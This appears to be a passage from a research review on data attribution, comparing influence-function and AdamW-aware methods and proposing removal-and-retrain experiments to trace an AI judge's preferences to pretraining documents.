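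Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, while most language models use AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step according to its recent gradients. They compared the methods' estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. The table gives the rank correlations for a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

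| Learning rate | Method assuming plain gradient descent | Method accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even the corrected estimates were rough at the two higher learning rates. Deng and colleagues also showed that errors accumulate over the steps between an example and the end of training. This makes it harder to trace verdicts to pretraining, because the rest of pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training may all come between a document and the verdict.

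Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on pretraining data. They removed every sentence they could find with a particular property, trained a second language model on the rest, and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. In one case, they removed sentences containing words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative. Accuracy on the relevant grammar test fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance, so the first model had evidently learned the rule from those sentences.

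The influence functions were much better at finding examples of some properties than of others. For one type of sentence beginning with "there", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples had the target property. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, found relevant sentences every time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that studies have reached different conclusions about whether gradient-based methods generally beat BM25.

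Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% mentioned only one part. These sentences may well have contributed, since a model can learn that "Paris" is a likely answer without reading that it is the capital of France. But a researcher who looked only at the most influential sentences could easily misunderstand how the model learned the fact.

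A judge's preferences are probably even harder to trace to training examples. Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a filter can isolate and that plausibly depend on particular sentences. A preference for standard English or confident prose could instead come from small contributions by millions of documents.

The choice of f also affects which training examples the method finds. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual choice, the loss on a test example, tends to find text about the general topic, while a measure of the specific trait finds more relevant examples. For a judge, f could be its activation along a bias direction, which would combine probing with data attribution.

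### Removing documents and retraining the judge

As of December 2026, no one seems to have traced an AI judge's verdict to individual pretraining documents. Sindlinger and colleagues removed documents and retrained, but they used small GPT-2-type language models, not judges. In the nearest experiment on verdicts, Feng and colleagues added text, pretraining RoBERTa further on partisan material before training it to detect hate speech and misinformation.

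In a small first removal experiment on judges, researchers could pretrain two language models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without a certain kind of document, then train a reward model from each on the same labels. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed, but this experiment would need several, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that judges differ even when their pretraining corpus is the same.

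If the preference weakened after the removal, the missing documents would be one cause of the preference. If it stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model could have learned the preference from other text. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, accuracy on those facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. Related sentences, or a general tendency to guess common answers, were apparently enough to produce most of the correct answers.
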